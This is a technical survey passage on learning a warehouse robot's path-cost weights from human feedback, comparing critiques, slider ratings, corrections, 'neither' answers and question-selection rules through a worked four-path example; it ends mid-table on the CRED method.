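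The feature-by-feature comparisons wouldn't help in the warehouse. The software already assumes that fewer violations are better, so asking whether the user prefers zero steps or one step in the pedestrian area reveals nothing about the weight.

Swapping the unmentioned features is more useful. Suppose the user keeps path 0 and mentions only the pedestrian area. The software then imagines that path 0 breaks the speed limit and path A doesn't. If the user would still choose path 0, then 100 + w(minor) ≤ 70 + w(major), or

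w(major) ≥ 30 + w(minor).

The major rule's weight is therefore at least 30, and the software shows B next. With this assumption, a user who only names the major rule helps the software as much as one who gives the more specific answer.

But the assumption can be wrong. If the minor rule had a weight of 20 and the major one a weight of 40, the user would still reject A and probably still name the pedestrian area. After the swap, though, path 0 would total 120 seconds and A only 110, so the user would choose A. If the software treated the imaginary choice as certain, it would discard the user's true weights. People often mention only their most important reason, even when others affected the choice.

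In simulations by Peng and colleagues, the full method learned an accurate reward from fewer pairs than a method that used choices alone. Its advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered, which is similar to a user rejecting a shortcut because of a single rule. The full method also worked with real people's written descriptions of their flight preferences, which the language model GPT-4 turned into lists of relevant features.

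Peng and colleagues also recruited 36 people, in three groups of 12. The first group only made choices, the second also compared individual features, and the third did both and described what mattered. The second group found the task more frustrating and took longer than the first. The third group did not differ significantly from the first on either measure, although it had the most to do.

This may mean that people like being able to explain themselves, but it could also be chance, because the groups were made up of different people, with only 12 in each. The researchers also gave participants scoring rules, so, unlike a warehouse user, they didn't have to work out what they wanted.

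### Reasons in the user's own words

A text box lets users give reasons that a list of rules might not include. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) pairs each choice with a short written reason such as "avoids collisions". The software represents both the robot's movement and the reason as lists of numbers. It splits the movement into parts related and unrelated to the reason, then learns to explain the choice using the related part.

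In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube always had the same colour in a given task, so the software could mistake a preference about size for one about colour. The researchers then swapped the colours. With training on two tasks, the software that learned only from choices correctly predicted 60% of the preferences in the picking task, compared with 82% for the best version that used reasons. With training on four tasks, however, accuracy for pulling the cube was 91% without reasons and 86% with them.

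When Hwang and colleagues supplied reasons for only a quarter of the choices, accuracy in the picking task was still 78%. A warehouse user might therefore need to explain only an occasional choice. We don't know whether reasons from real users would work as well, because Hwang and colleagues generated the reasons automatically and tested everything in simulation.

The version that reached 82% also assumes that the two movements are equally good apart from the stated reason, which is rarely true in the warehouse. If we applied this to paths 0 and A, with the pedestrian area as the reason, the minor violation would have to cancel out the 30 seconds that A saves, so the minor rule would get a weight of 30 instead of 5. A second version assumes only that the stated reason makes more difference than everything else. This fits the warehouse better, but the second version reached only 63% in the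 same test.

Users can also comment on a single path instead of choosing between two. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), Yang, Jun and colleagues showed people one robot movement at a time and let them type remarks such as "move farther from the stove". The software combines the movement and the remark to represent an imaginary improved movement, and learns that the user prefers the improved movement to the one they saw. It also assumes the user picked the remark that would help most.

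Ten people used this method and ordinary pairwise comparison to teach a robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Language scored 23.9% higher on average in their survey answers. Participants also spent 11.3% less time on each response with language, even though they had to type, perhaps because they watched only one movement. Nine found language time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons. But more people found comparisons convenient (eight, compared with six for language).

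This would let a warehouse user object to the pedestrian area even when every path they have seen goes through it. The software still wouldn't learn from the remark how many seconds of delay the user would accept to avoid the area. It also needs preparation. Yang and colleagues collected 321 movements and almost 500 sentences before the robot arm could learn from remarks. A warehouse system would have to connect users' words to rules that differ on every map, although it could ask users to name each rule as they draw it.

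### Reasons for choosing between navigation paths

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the warehouse problem. The researchers collected 350 human answers about pairs of paths for a simulated off-road robot. Each answer included a choice and one or more reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained a neural network to predict both, then trained the robot using the network's estimate of people's preferences.

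Three people then compared the robots' paths without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows results for the stronger of the two settings for human feedback. *Smoothing* penalizes the network for giving extreme scores or scores that change abruptly along a path, and it requires no extra input from users.

| Training | Trips completed without collision | Preferred in blind comparisons |
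|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothing | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and smoothing | 73.3% | 80.0% |

People preferred the robot's paths much more often when it learned from reasons as well as choices, but smoothing did even better in both success rate and blind comparisons. Adding reasons to smoothing lowered the success rate and barely changed the blind comparisons, although the robot stayed slightly farther from obstacles. At the weaker setting, smoothing with reasons had the highest success rate, but reasons again did not improve the results of the blind comparisons.

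Reasons could still be useful in the warehouse. Nayak and colleagues trained the network to predict people's reasons, but the training didn't require it to base its scores on the features people named. In the four-path example, a reason restricts the weights directly. The warehouse software also has far fewer numbers to learn than a neural network, so it needs less smoothing. Still, the result shows that researchers should compare reasons with simpler improvements as well as with choices alone.

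### When the robot names the feature

The software can also name the feature it is unsure about and ask the user to focus on it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that names such a feature before asking for another demonstration, and Merker and colleagues adapted the idea to pairwise queries.

Like the feature query, asking which constraint decided the choice can't reveal anything about a violation common to both paths. The software assumes that users ignore every feature it hasn't named, so it learns nothing from a pair in which the named features are equal.

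Participants found the questions easier to answer and understood their purpose better when the robot named the feature. But they didn't feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, or clearly prefer this method overall. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked being the one to balance the features.

In the warehouse, the question would have to include the travel time as well as the rule. If the software asked the user to consider only the pedestrian area, they would always pick the path that stays out of it. It could instead ask, "Ignoring the speed limit, would you accept a 30-second delay to keep the robot out of the pedestrian area?" This question gives the same lower bound as the more specific reason in the four-path example, and the user only has to answer yes or no.

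## Marking bad sections, stating strength and rejecting both

A user who names the decisive rule still has to choose between two paths. Other kinds of answer let users mark bad sections of a single path, say how much better one path is, redraw a path, or reject both. These answers differ in how much they reveal of what a choice leaves out: which violation mattered, what the user thinks of a violation both paths share, whether either path is acceptable, and any fault that no rule covers.

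### Marking the good and bad parts of a path

In a *critique*, the user marks which sections of a single path are good and which are bad. In Cui and Niekum's 2018 method, the user places dividing points along the path and labels each section between them, and the software applies that label to every step in the section. In their simulations, two dividing points were enough on average to label all eight steps of a path.

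The labels have a narrow meaning. A step is good if the robot could do no better from that place, and bad if another step would have been better. The software assumes that

Probability of labelling step a good = exp(α · Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(α · Q(b))

Here Q(a) is the total reward the robot can still collect if it takes step a and then continues as well as it can. The sum covers every step available from the same place. A higher α means more reliable labels. The probability of a bad label is one minus the probability of a good one. The software multiplies the probabilities of all the labels to measure how well a candidate reward function explains them.

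In the warehouse, Q would be the negative of the remaining path cost. By the times in the four-path example, speeding saves 12 seconds and cutting through the pedestrian area saves 18, whatever the robot does on the rest of the trip. Suppose the user sees only path A and marks the stretch through the pedestrian area as bad and everything else, including the speeding, as good. If the labels are correct, avoiding the area is worth an extra 18 seconds, so w(major) ≥ 18, and slowing down is not worth an extra 12, so w(minor) ≤ 12. Path B is the best path for all such weights, so one critique is enough to find it, compared with two or three choices between pairs.

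The table adds the critique to the earlier comparison of three combinations of weights, with α at 0.1 and counting only the two decisions that matter:

| Weights (minor, major) | Best path | After a choice | After a choice and a reason | After a critique of path A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 60) | B | 33% | 66% | 97% |
| (60, 5) | C | 33% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| (50, 50) | 0 | 34% | 34% | 3% |

The reason couldn't rule out a user who minds both violations equally. The critique nearly does, because the user has called the speeding good.

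All this depends on users following the instructions that Cui and Niekum assume they have, which are to call the best steps good and all others bad. A warehouse user might instead mark the speeding as bad because it breaks a rule they drew, even though they would accept it to save 12 seconds. The software would then conclude that w(minor) ≥ 12 and send the robot along path 0. The Waterloo screen highlighted every broken rule, which could encourage this mistake.

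Critiques can also deal with a violation that two paths share, since the user judges each step against everything else the robot could do. But if the pedestrian area covers the only doorway, crossing it is the best step available and the user should call it good even if they dislike it, so a good label doesn't mean that the path is acceptable. Marking sections also can't separate two rules that the robot breaks on the same step. If the user marks a stretch beside a workbench as bad and the robot breaks no known rule there, the mark shows where a rule might be missing, although the user may only be objecting to a slow detour.

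Cui and Niekum tested the method in simulation on crossing an 8-by-8 grid whose cells had up to 48 random features and on placing an object on a table relative to two others. They compared it with critiques of random paths and with an earlier method in which a person gives the right step at places where the software is uncertain.

Critiques of well-chosen paths worked much better than critiques of random ones. In the grids, asking for the right step worked better than critiques at first, but the two methods were about equal after 12 rounds. On the table task, critiques were ahead after five rounds. Cui and Niekum had expected critiques to start slowly because most places offer more wrong steps than right ones, so a bad label rules out only one of several mistakes. This is a drawback for undesirable paths, which will get mostly bad labels.

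Critiques also performed better for the same amount of effort, but this result assumes that placing a dividing point takes as much work as demonstrating a step. Nobody measured this, because a program labelled the paths from the true reward, and a study with human users was only planned. The experiments also didn't compare critiques with pairwise choices, so they don't show which would suit a frustrated warehouse user better. Critiques also require a lot of computation, because the software has to solve the planning problem many times for every step it considers asking about.

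Four years earlier, in *PlanIt*, Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) had put short videos of a simulated robot's paths online and asked real people to mark parts of each video as good, neutral or bad. The robot drove through bedrooms and living rooms where people were watching television, talking or working. The researchers collected labels for 2,500 paths in 122 rooms.

People didn't say why a section was bad, so the software had to work out which activity the robot had disturbed. This was hard because one spot could block the view of several people watching the same television. The software alternated between estimating which activity each bad label referred to and updating its model of where people don't want the robot. The researchers trained the model on one kind of room and tested it on the other. It ranked the worse path above the better one 27% of the time in bedrooms and 17% of the time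 in living rooms. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time.

Jain and colleagues gave each path the score of its worst section, so one bad section made the whole path bad. This rule would be too strict for the warehouse, where a user may accept a violation that saves enough time.

Patel (2019), in *Active Preference Learning Using Trajectory Segmentation*, combines critiques with choices. The software cuts two simulated car journeys into segments, for instance where the speed or heading changes, and the user picks the better journey for each segment. Patel reports faster learning than when users compare whole journeys. In the warehouse, a user comparing paths 0 and A by segment could prefer A in the corridor and path 0 around the pedestrian area, which gives the same two limits as the critique. But two warehouse paths may run through different aisles, so their segments won't always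 match up, and the user can still face two bad options within a segment.

### Saying how strongly

A user who picks the less bad of two paths may want to add that it is only slightly better. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes *scale feedback*, in which users answer by setting a slider between the two paths. The middle means no preference, and either end means a strong one.

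The slider position ψ runs from 0 in the middle to 1 at the end belonging to the preferred path P. In terms of path cost, the model is

C(Q) − C(P) = ψ · s

where s is the cost difference at which the user pushes the slider all the way. The software doesn't know s and has to learn it along with the weights. If the slider is at the very end, the difference could be larger than s, so the equation becomes C(Q) − C(P) ≥ s.

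With two constraints and a known s, a plain choice narrows the feasible set to one side of a line, while a slider answer short of the end narrows it to the line itself. Even a slider answer at the end moves the boundary further in than a plain choice does. Wilde and colleagues prove that, if users make no mistakes, the feasible set after slider answers lies inside the one after plain choices about the same pairs.

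Suppose s is 49 seconds in the four-path example, which is the largest cost difference between any two of the paths. Path 0 is 35 seconds better than path A, so the user sets the slider to 35/49, or about 0.71. The software can then calculate that

w(minor) + w(major) = 30 + 0.71 × 49 = 65.

The true weights of 5 and 60 fit, but so do 60 and 5, because the slider measures the whole bundle more precisely without showing which violation mattered. A second question separates the two weights. Path B is seven seconds better than path 0, so the user sets the slider to 0.14, which gives w(minor) = 12 − 0.14 × 49 ≈ 5. The major rule's weight must then be about 60. Plain choices about this trip could not have determined these values, however many the user made.

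The software needs s for this, but slider answers about these four paths can't determine it, because a larger s with different weights would explain all of them equally well. The simplest remedy would be to show the user two paths that differ only in travel time. If they set the slider to 0.29 for a 14-second difference, s must be about 49. The Waterloo method would never present such a pair, because it doesn't propose a slower path with the same violations.

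Real slider answers are also much less exact. From pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues estimated a typical error of 0.35 on the slider, which would be 17 seconds in this example. Plain choices had already narrowed the minor rule's weight to a 12-second range, so the software would have to average many slider answers to do better.

A violation that both paths share still has no effect, because its weight cancels out of C(Q) − C(P) wherever the user puts the slider. The slider position also doesn't show whether either path is acceptable. A slider could even make matters worse if the user strongly rejects a path because it passes the workbench, since the software will attribute a large cost difference to the wrong rules.

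Wilde and colleagues first simulated 71 sets of preferences about driving, with ten features. They compared the slider with choices that included an "about equal" option. After 20 questions, the estimated weights matched the true ones more closely with the slider. When the software chose the most informative pairs, their similarity was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with choices, where 1 is a perfect match. The driving had less room to improve, since it earned 97% of the possible reward with choices and all of it with the slider.

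Two online studies with 18 and 14 people then used videos of a robot arm serving a drink. Participants answered ten questions with each method. The software predicted further answers better when it had learned from the slider, but those further answers were also given with the slider. Participants didn't rate the robot behaviour learned from the slider significantly higher than the behaviour learned from choices. They found choices slightly easier than the slider and just as expressive. The case for the slider therefore depends on what the robot learns from it. Neither study looked separately at pairs of bad paths, so it is unknown whether the slider makes choosing between them less frustrating.

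### Improving a path instead of choosing

Users could also change a path they dislike. In *coactive feedback*, the robot proposes a path and the user responds with one that is slightly better, but not necessarily the best. Jain, Sharma and colleagues built this for two robots with seven-jointed arms in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016). Users could pick a better path from a ranked list, or correct a point along the path by pushing the arm or dragging a marker on a screen.

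Jain and colleagues recommend correcting movements by hand when the best ones on the list are "all bad but ordered correctly". The user can't give useful feedback by reordering such a list, just as a warehouse user gains little from ranking two bad paths.

Their software adjusts its weights after each correction by the difference in features between the new movement and the old one. The Waterloo software could treat a correction as a choice in which the user supplies the winning path. Suppose it shows paths 0 and A, and the user drags A out of the pedestrian area, which turns it into B. Since B is better than A,

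88 + w(minor) ≤ 70 + w(minor) + w(major),

so w(major) ≥ 18. Both paths include the speeding, so the correction reveals nothing about the minor rule. If the user adds that the new path is also better than path 0, w(minor) is at most 12 and the software can stop.

Corrections can also reveal the weight of a violation that every path on the screen shares, if the violation can be avoided. They could also expose a missing rule. If the user moves a path away from the workbench, making it slower without removing any violation, no combination of penalties can explain why they prefer it. Unless the new path uses a road the user likes, the software could infer from this one correction that a rule is missing and ask the user to draw it. But a corrected path may still be unacceptable, because the user has only said that it is an improvement.

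The robot can learn from imperfect corrections. If each one recovers, on average, at least a fixed fraction of the gap between the robot's path and the best path, the upper limit on the robot's average shortfall halves each time the number of corrections quadruples. In the example, path A has a cost of 135 seconds and the best path 93, a gap of 42 seconds. A user who replaced A with path 0, at 100 seconds, would recover 35 of those seconds, or 83%. Corrections that fall below the fixed fraction add to the limit.

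Five people each taught a robot ten grocery-checkout tasks. Each task took an average of 5.5 minutes and needed about three selections from the list and two manual corrections. Harder tasks needed more manual corrections. Two other people taught a second robot household tasks by dragging points on a screen, which Jain and colleagues found harder for users than moving the arm. Dragging a path on a flat map should be easier than posing an arm with seven joints, and warehouse users have already drawn their rules on the same map. But users need to know or guess that a better path exists.

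The PlanIt experiments included this method as a comparison. It put paths in the wrong order 33% of the time in bedrooms and 34% in living rooms, which was worse than PlanIt. But the correction method had learned from fewer rooms, so this result doesn't show that labels are better than corrections.

### Saying that neither path will do

A user who doesn't want to pick either path may mean one of three things, and the software should respond differently to each. In the table, L is the highest path cost the user would accept for the trip.

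| The user means | In the model | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| "They are equally good" | C(P) = C(Q) | Keep only weights that make the costs equal |
| "I can't compare them" | Nothing about the costs | Leave the weights alone |
| "Neither is acceptable" | C(P) > L and C(Q) > L | Rule out weights that make either path acceptable |

Confusing these answers can make the software learn the wrong weights. Suppose it shows paths A and C, both of which cross the pedestrian area, and the user presses "tie" because they want neither. The software would infer that 70 + w(minor) + w(major) = 82 + w(major), so w(minor) = 12, which rules out the true weight of 5.

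The contractors who compared clips for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* had a "tie" button and a "can't tell" button, but none for "neither". The software recorded a tie as an even split between the two clips and discarded the pair after "can't tell". One task was to keep a pendulum upright, and the instructions told contractors to expect many ties between pendulums that had fallen over. A tie is correct there because both clips are equally bad, but contractors would also have used it for two successful clips.

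To see what "neither" could teach, suppose the user has already accepted path 0, so L is at least 100 seconds. The software now shows paths A and C, and the user says that A is better but neither is acceptable. The choice alone gives w(minor) ≤ 12 and reveals nothing about the major rule, because both paths break it once. The two rejections add

70 + w(minor) + w(major) > 100 and 82 + w(major) > 100.

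The major rule's weight must therefore be above 18. Path B is now the best path for all remaining weights, although the user has never seen it. A shared violation no longer cancels out, because the software compares each path with the limit instead of with the other path. In effect, the user has compared both paths with path 0 without looking at it again.

The software doesn't need the exact limit, but it needs some information that relates the limit to the weights. If the user has never accepted a path or stated a limit, almost any weights would fit the rejections, since the limit L could be very low. A path that breaks no rules is especially useful here because its cost is already known. The limit would also have to vary between trips, as 100 seconds may be reasonable for a drive across the building but far too long for one to the next aisle.

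Discarding the pair loses all of this and leaves the feasible set unchanged, so the next question may include the pedestrian area again. Yet researchers commonly model the answer this way. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-learning methods, includes a simulated teacher that skips a pair when both clips score below a threshold, and the learner then discards the pair. *RIME* (2024) uses the same teacher alongside another that answers "equal" when the scores are close. The first teacher skips only when both clips are bad, so each skip gives the same information as "neither". With real people, discarding makes more sense if the same button also covers "I can't tell", but a separate button for each answer would remove that ambiguity.

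To stop users from avoiding every difficult trade-off this way, the software could ask which path is better and then whether each is acceptable. If an acceptable path is always preferred to an unacceptable one, six combinations of answers make sense, so each comparison can provide up to about 2.6 bits of information instead of one. The Waterloo study already collected such ratings, so a similar system could use them without asking users for anything new.

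Some robots already learn from labels of this kind. *ROIAL* (2020) deals with exoskeletons, which move the wearer's legs, so the user physically feels a bad option. It collects qualitative feedback on gaits as well as preferences between them. It sets apart a "region of avoidance" for gaits that feel unsafe or uncomfortable, so that the wearer doesn't have to keep trying them. Bıyık also combines comparisons with *ordinal* labels, which place each option in one of several ordered categories. A warehouse version could stop showing paths that the user is almost certain to reject. There is still no direct evidence that letting users answer "neither" makes them less frustrated.

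### When both answers from a language model are bad

People who train language models often ask which of two responses is better, but both may be wrong or unsafe. Pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on them does not provide absolute measurements.

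Rho and Lee add the option of rejecting every response and fix its score at zero. A response with a positive score is then better than no response at all. For two responses with scores R₁ and R₂, their model gives

Probability of rejecting both = 1 / (1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

People reject both paths 79% of the time when both score −2, but only 6% of the time when both score 2. If they had to choose one, they would pick each path half the time in either case.

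This treats a "both are bad" vote as information about each response, as the limit L does for paths. But the vote alone doesn't show which response is worse, so developers who also want a ranking would have to ask for it separately. Rho and Lee acknowledge that their formula is an approximation and would need refining where the alternatives are closely related.

Developers can also collect good-or-bad labels on single responses. These labels show whether a response is acceptable, but not what was wrong with a bad response or which of two good ones is better. A separate safety label covers one possible fault, so a response can score well on helpfulness and still fail on safety. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists numerical ratings, critiques and labels for individual rules among the data that developers can use alongside comparisons. Labels for individual rules are closest to what the frustrated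 warehouse users wanted, because someone can mark the same broken rule in both responses without having to prefer either.

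## Choosing pairs that are easier to answer

Most of these richer answers need extra controls on the screen and more work from the user. A designer could instead keep asking which path is better and change how the software picks the two paths. Researchers have proposed three main selection rules. Under each rule, the software scores the possible pairs and shows the highest-scoring one. Unlike the Waterloo method, these rules don't require the pair to include the current best path.

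### Removing the most candidate weights

Sadigh and colleagues choose the pair whose answer should eliminate the largest share of the candidate weights. This rule is *volume removal*. For two paths, the score is

V = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the user picks the first path, averaged over all the weights that are still possible. V reaches its maximum of one half when both answers are equally likely. In driving simulations, Sadigh and colleagues' method learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively.

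In the four-path example, path 0 takes 100 seconds and breaks no rules. Path A takes 70 seconds, but breaks the speed limit and crosses the pedestrian area. Path B takes 88 seconds and only breaks the speed limit, while path C takes 82 seconds and only crosses the pedestrian area. The table shows the scores of every pair for the first question, assuming that the user makes no mistakes and that all weights from 0 to 100 seconds are equally likely. It includes information gain and maximum regret, which the next two subsections explain.

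| Pair | Volume removal | Information gain | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and A | 0.09 | 0.26 bits | 4.13 |
| 0 and B | 0.21 | 0.53 bits | 3.02 |
| 0 and C | 0.30 | 0.68 bits | 3.04 |
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.68 bits | 3.19 |
| A and C | 0.21 | 0.53 bits | 3.24 |
| B and C | 0.49 | 0.99 bits | 4.36 |

The pair B and C has the highest volume removal score because 44% of the possible weights favour B and 56% favour C. The pair 0 and A, which the minimum-weight search shows first, has the lowest score.

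Volume removal has a flaw when the software allows for mistakes. It gives two identical paths the highest possible score, as Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). Suppose the software shows path B twice, side by side. The user picks each copy half the time, whatever their weights, so V is 0.5, higher than the 0.49 for B and C. The software halves the probability of every combination of weights, and the formula counts this as removing half of them. But when the software rescales the probabilities to add up to one, they are the same as before.

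In practice, the software usually avoids this because its search stops at another pair that merely scores better than its neighbours. Even so, the two paths are often so similar in value that people struggle to choose.

### Accounting for the user's ability to answer

Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing the pair with the highest information gain instead:

Information gain = H(p) − average of H(p_w)

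Here p_w is the probability that a user with weights w picks the first path, and p is the average of p_w over all possible weights. H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is therefore the uncertainty in the software's prediction of the answer, and the second is the user's own uncertainty when choosing.

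For two identical paths, both terms are 1, so the information gain is zero. If half of the possible weights favour each path, and users with any of these weights would pick their favourite 90% of the time, the information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the paths differed enough for users to pick their favourite 99% of the time, the gain would be 0.92 bits. Information gain is therefore highest when the software can't predict the answer but the user finds it obvious.

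Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on 100 simulated users in each of four tasks. Depending on the task, users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers with information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. Randomly picked pairs led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, so volume removal chose harder pairs than random selection did. Adding an "about equal" option more than halved the number of wrong answers with either rule.

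Fifteen people then answered questions about simulated driving and a simulated robot that throws objects into baskets, and 12 people answered questions about the movements of a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen with each rule, in a mixed order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the driving and throwing tasks, they also compared the final results and preferred the behaviour learned with information gain.

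The 2019 paper claimed that choosing questions one at a time by information gain would come close to the best possible sequence, but *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* withdraws this mathematical guarantee. The experimental results don't depend on it.

More recent work also tries to make options both informative and easy to compare. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) describes an ideal question as one whose options balance similarity and distinctness, and applies this idea to tasks such as tuning the controller of a simulated mobile robot.

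### Choosing by the cost of being wrong

Many weights lead to the same path, so a question can reveal a lot about the weights without changing what the robot does. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* therefore scores pairs by the cost of acting on the wrong weights. If P is the best path for one possible set of weights and Q is the best for another, the *regret* of P is

r(P, Q) = C(P) / C(Q), with both costs calculated using Q's weights.

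A regret of 2 means that a user with Q's weights would find P twice as costly as their best path. The software adds this regret to the regret of Q under P's weights and shows the pair with the largest total. When users can make mistakes, it multiplies this total by the probabilities of the two sets of weights, so that unlikely weights count for less.

For paths B and C, the total is largest when one set of weights puts all 100 seconds on the pedestrian area and the other puts them all on the speed limit. Under the first set, C has a cost of 182 seconds and B has a cost of 88, a ratio of 2.07. Under the second, B has a cost of 188 seconds and C has a cost of 82, a ratio of 2.29. The two ratios add up to the 4.36 in the table.

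Wilde and his co-authors compared maximum regret with information gain in simulation. In one task, which closely resembles the warehouse, a robot crosses a building with 18 areas that simulated users want it to use or avoid, and each user answers ten questions. With maximum regret, the robot found the best path within five questions in nearly all trials. With information gain, the typical trial took eight, and the average path was still about 15% worse than the best one.

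Maximum regret found better paths, although the estimated weights were equally poor with both rules. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) likewise notes that choosing questions based on uncertainty about the weights can be suboptimal.

Maximum regret also made questions easier in one of the driving tasks, where simulated users had a 94% chance of answering correctly, compared with 84% for information gain. In the building, the figure was 99% for both methods, and doing well on one trip didn't predict doing well on another, because each weight applied to a particular area. Wilde and his co-authors left a study with real users to future work.

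### An informative pair can still be two bad paths

In the four-path example, all three rules pick B and C for the first question. This suits the user in the example, whose favourite path is B. But another user might have weights of 50 seconds for the speed limit and 60 for the pedestrian area. For them, B has a cost of 138 seconds and C 142. They would much rather have path 0, which has a cost of 100 but isn't shown. Both B and C are worse than path 0 for 72% of the weights the software considers possible at this point.

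None of the rules checks whether the user would accept either path. Volume removal and information gain use only the predicted answers, which stay the same if both paths get worse by the same amount. Adding 100 seconds to the costs of B and C would lower their maximum regret score to 3.08, because the score uses ratios, but the software never rejects a pair because its costs are too high.

The one safeguard in maximum regret is that each path must be the best for some possible user. This excludes pointless detours, but a user can still hate the best path available.

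Information gain steers the software away from pairs of equally bad paths, since the user would find it hard to choose between them. But a bad path paired with a much worse one can still score highly because the choice is easy, so information gain doesn't solve the problem that frustrated the Waterloo participants. The participants who rated the questions in the 2019 study said how easy it was to choose, not whether they liked the paths.

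The options may also fail to improve as the robot learns. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that information gain favours options that the software's current estimate rates as equally good but that have very different features. In their model, such options tend to have a reward close to zero under that estimate. As the estimate approaches the user's true preferences, the user also finds these options mediocre, so the robot seems to make no progress even though its estimate is becoming accurate.

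Dennler and colleagues developed CMA-ES-IG to avoid this problem. It asks users to rank several movements, but it could show two and ask users to choose one. The method still has no minimum standard for the movements it shows, so the early questions could contain only bad options.

### Pairs that differ in one rule

The software can avoid bundled violations more directly by showing two paths that differ only in travel time and one rule. In the four-path example, it could ask about paths 0 and B to test the speed limit, then about A and B to test the pedestrian area. These two answers are enough to find the best path for any user.

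If the software starts with B and C, the user in the example has to answer three questions. Choosing B shows only that w(major) ≥ w(minor) + 6, which leaves both other comparisons open. The pair with the highest score can lead to more questions overall because all three rules look only one question ahead.

The small example happens to contain every pair we need. On a real map, avoiding the pedestrian area may mean taking a different aisle with its own one-way road and slow zone. Some rules always apply to the same steps, so no pair of paths for that trip can separate them. The Waterloo planner also isn't designed to find pairs that separate the rules. It finds the best path for a given set of weights, and changing one weight can change several violations at once.

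The software could settle for pairs that differ *mainly* in one rule. Bıyık and colleagues do this by subtracting a cost from the information gain:

Cost of a pair = ε − largest feature difference + second-largest feature difference

The constant ε sets the base penalty for asking a question. If we apply the formula to violations and leave out travel time, a pair that differs by one violation of a single rule has a penalty of ε − 1. B and C differ by one violation of each rule, so their penalty is ε. After we subtract the penalties, the pair 0 and C and the pair A and B each score 1.68 − ε, while B and C score only 0.99 − ε. The software would now start with a pair that differs in one rule. A designer would still have to decide how many bits of information a simpler pair is worth.

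Bıyık and colleagues tested this cost only on simulated users, to see whether it helped the software stop asking at the right time. They suggest that such pairs are easier to interpret, but they didn't ask people to compare them with other pairs.

The closest evidence from real users comes from a study by Merker and colleagues. The robot learned more when its starting assumptions focused the questions on uncertain features. In simulation, this improved on standard preference learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. But several features could be uncertain at once, so the two paths could differ in more than one.

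Users can also dislike both paths in a pair that differs in only one rule. Paths A and C differ only in the speed limit, but both cross the pedestrian area. Asking about them gives the same information about the speed limit as asking about 0 and B, and the two pairs score equally in the table on both volume removal and information gain. The software could therefore ask about 0 and B instead, but it would need a way to identify which pair the user would find unpleasant.

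### Limiting questions to acceptable paths

One way to choose easier pairs is to estimate how likely each path is to be acceptable, and show a pair only if at least one path is likely enough. Suppose the user has said path 0 is acceptable, and we use its cost of 100 seconds as the limit. Before any comparisons, path C has an 18% chance of being within the limit, B has 12% and A has 4.5%.

If the software required one path to have at least a 50% chance, every pair would include path 0. The most informative such pair, 0 and C, provides 0.68 bits, compared with 0.99 for B and C. The user keeps path 0, then accepts B in the next question, and the software has found the best path. Each answer provides less information, but the user needs two questions instead of three and always has an acceptable path on the screen.

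If *both* paths had to pass, the software couldn't show the user any pair, because only path 0 is probably acceptable. It could use a lower threshold, but a strict one limits it to paths it already predicts are acceptable. It might then never learn that the user would happily accept a shortcut it predicts is bad.

Even the milder version limits what the robot can learn. In the example, the weight of the pedestrian area could still be anything from 18 to 100 seconds. If a blocked aisle later forces the robot to choose between the pedestrian area and a one-way road, it will need a better estimate. The software could save these unpleasant questions for trips where every path is bad and then tell the user that it has found no better route.

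The question can remain a plain two-way choice, but the software needs another source for the acceptability limit because choices alone can't reveal it. *ROIAL*, the method for exoskeletons, gets the limit from users' ratings of the gaits they try. Bıyık reports tests in simulation and with three non-disabled people, covering four characteristics of the gait. These tests show that the approach can work on a real device, but not whether people find the questions less frustrating or how well the limit would work for paths on a map.

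### Changing the map

If the map doesn't offer a useful pair, the software can ask about an imaginary one. *CRED* does this in two stages. For a given environment, it samples sets of weights that fit the answers so far, keeps a varied selection, and plans the best path for each. It then picks the pair with the highest information gain. An outer search repeats this in different versions of the environment and keeps the version with the most informative pair:

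max over environments θ of [ max over pairs (P, Q) in θ of information gain(P, Q; θ) ]

Tung, Kumar and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks. In one, a spacecraft had to land in winds of varying strength. In another, a robot arm carried coffee across a table while the software moved the objects on it. In the third, a delivery robot crossed a street network whose surfaces the software could change, for example from grass to gravel.

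The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and estimated rewards. With ten simulated users, the final correlation was 0.998 for landing, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for navigation. It passed 0.95 within four questions for landing and ten for the table, while navigation needed around 16 questions to reach its lower final correlation. Removing either stage slowed learning or lowered final accuracy.

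Twenty-five people then tried the table and navigation tasks, answering six questions per task with each of three methods. One alternative showed random paths in random environments. The other planned paths from the software's average estimate of the weights and added some random variation. The table gives median results:

| Method | Accuracy, table | Accuracy, navigation | Workload (lower is better) | Ease of choosing (out of 7) |
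|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
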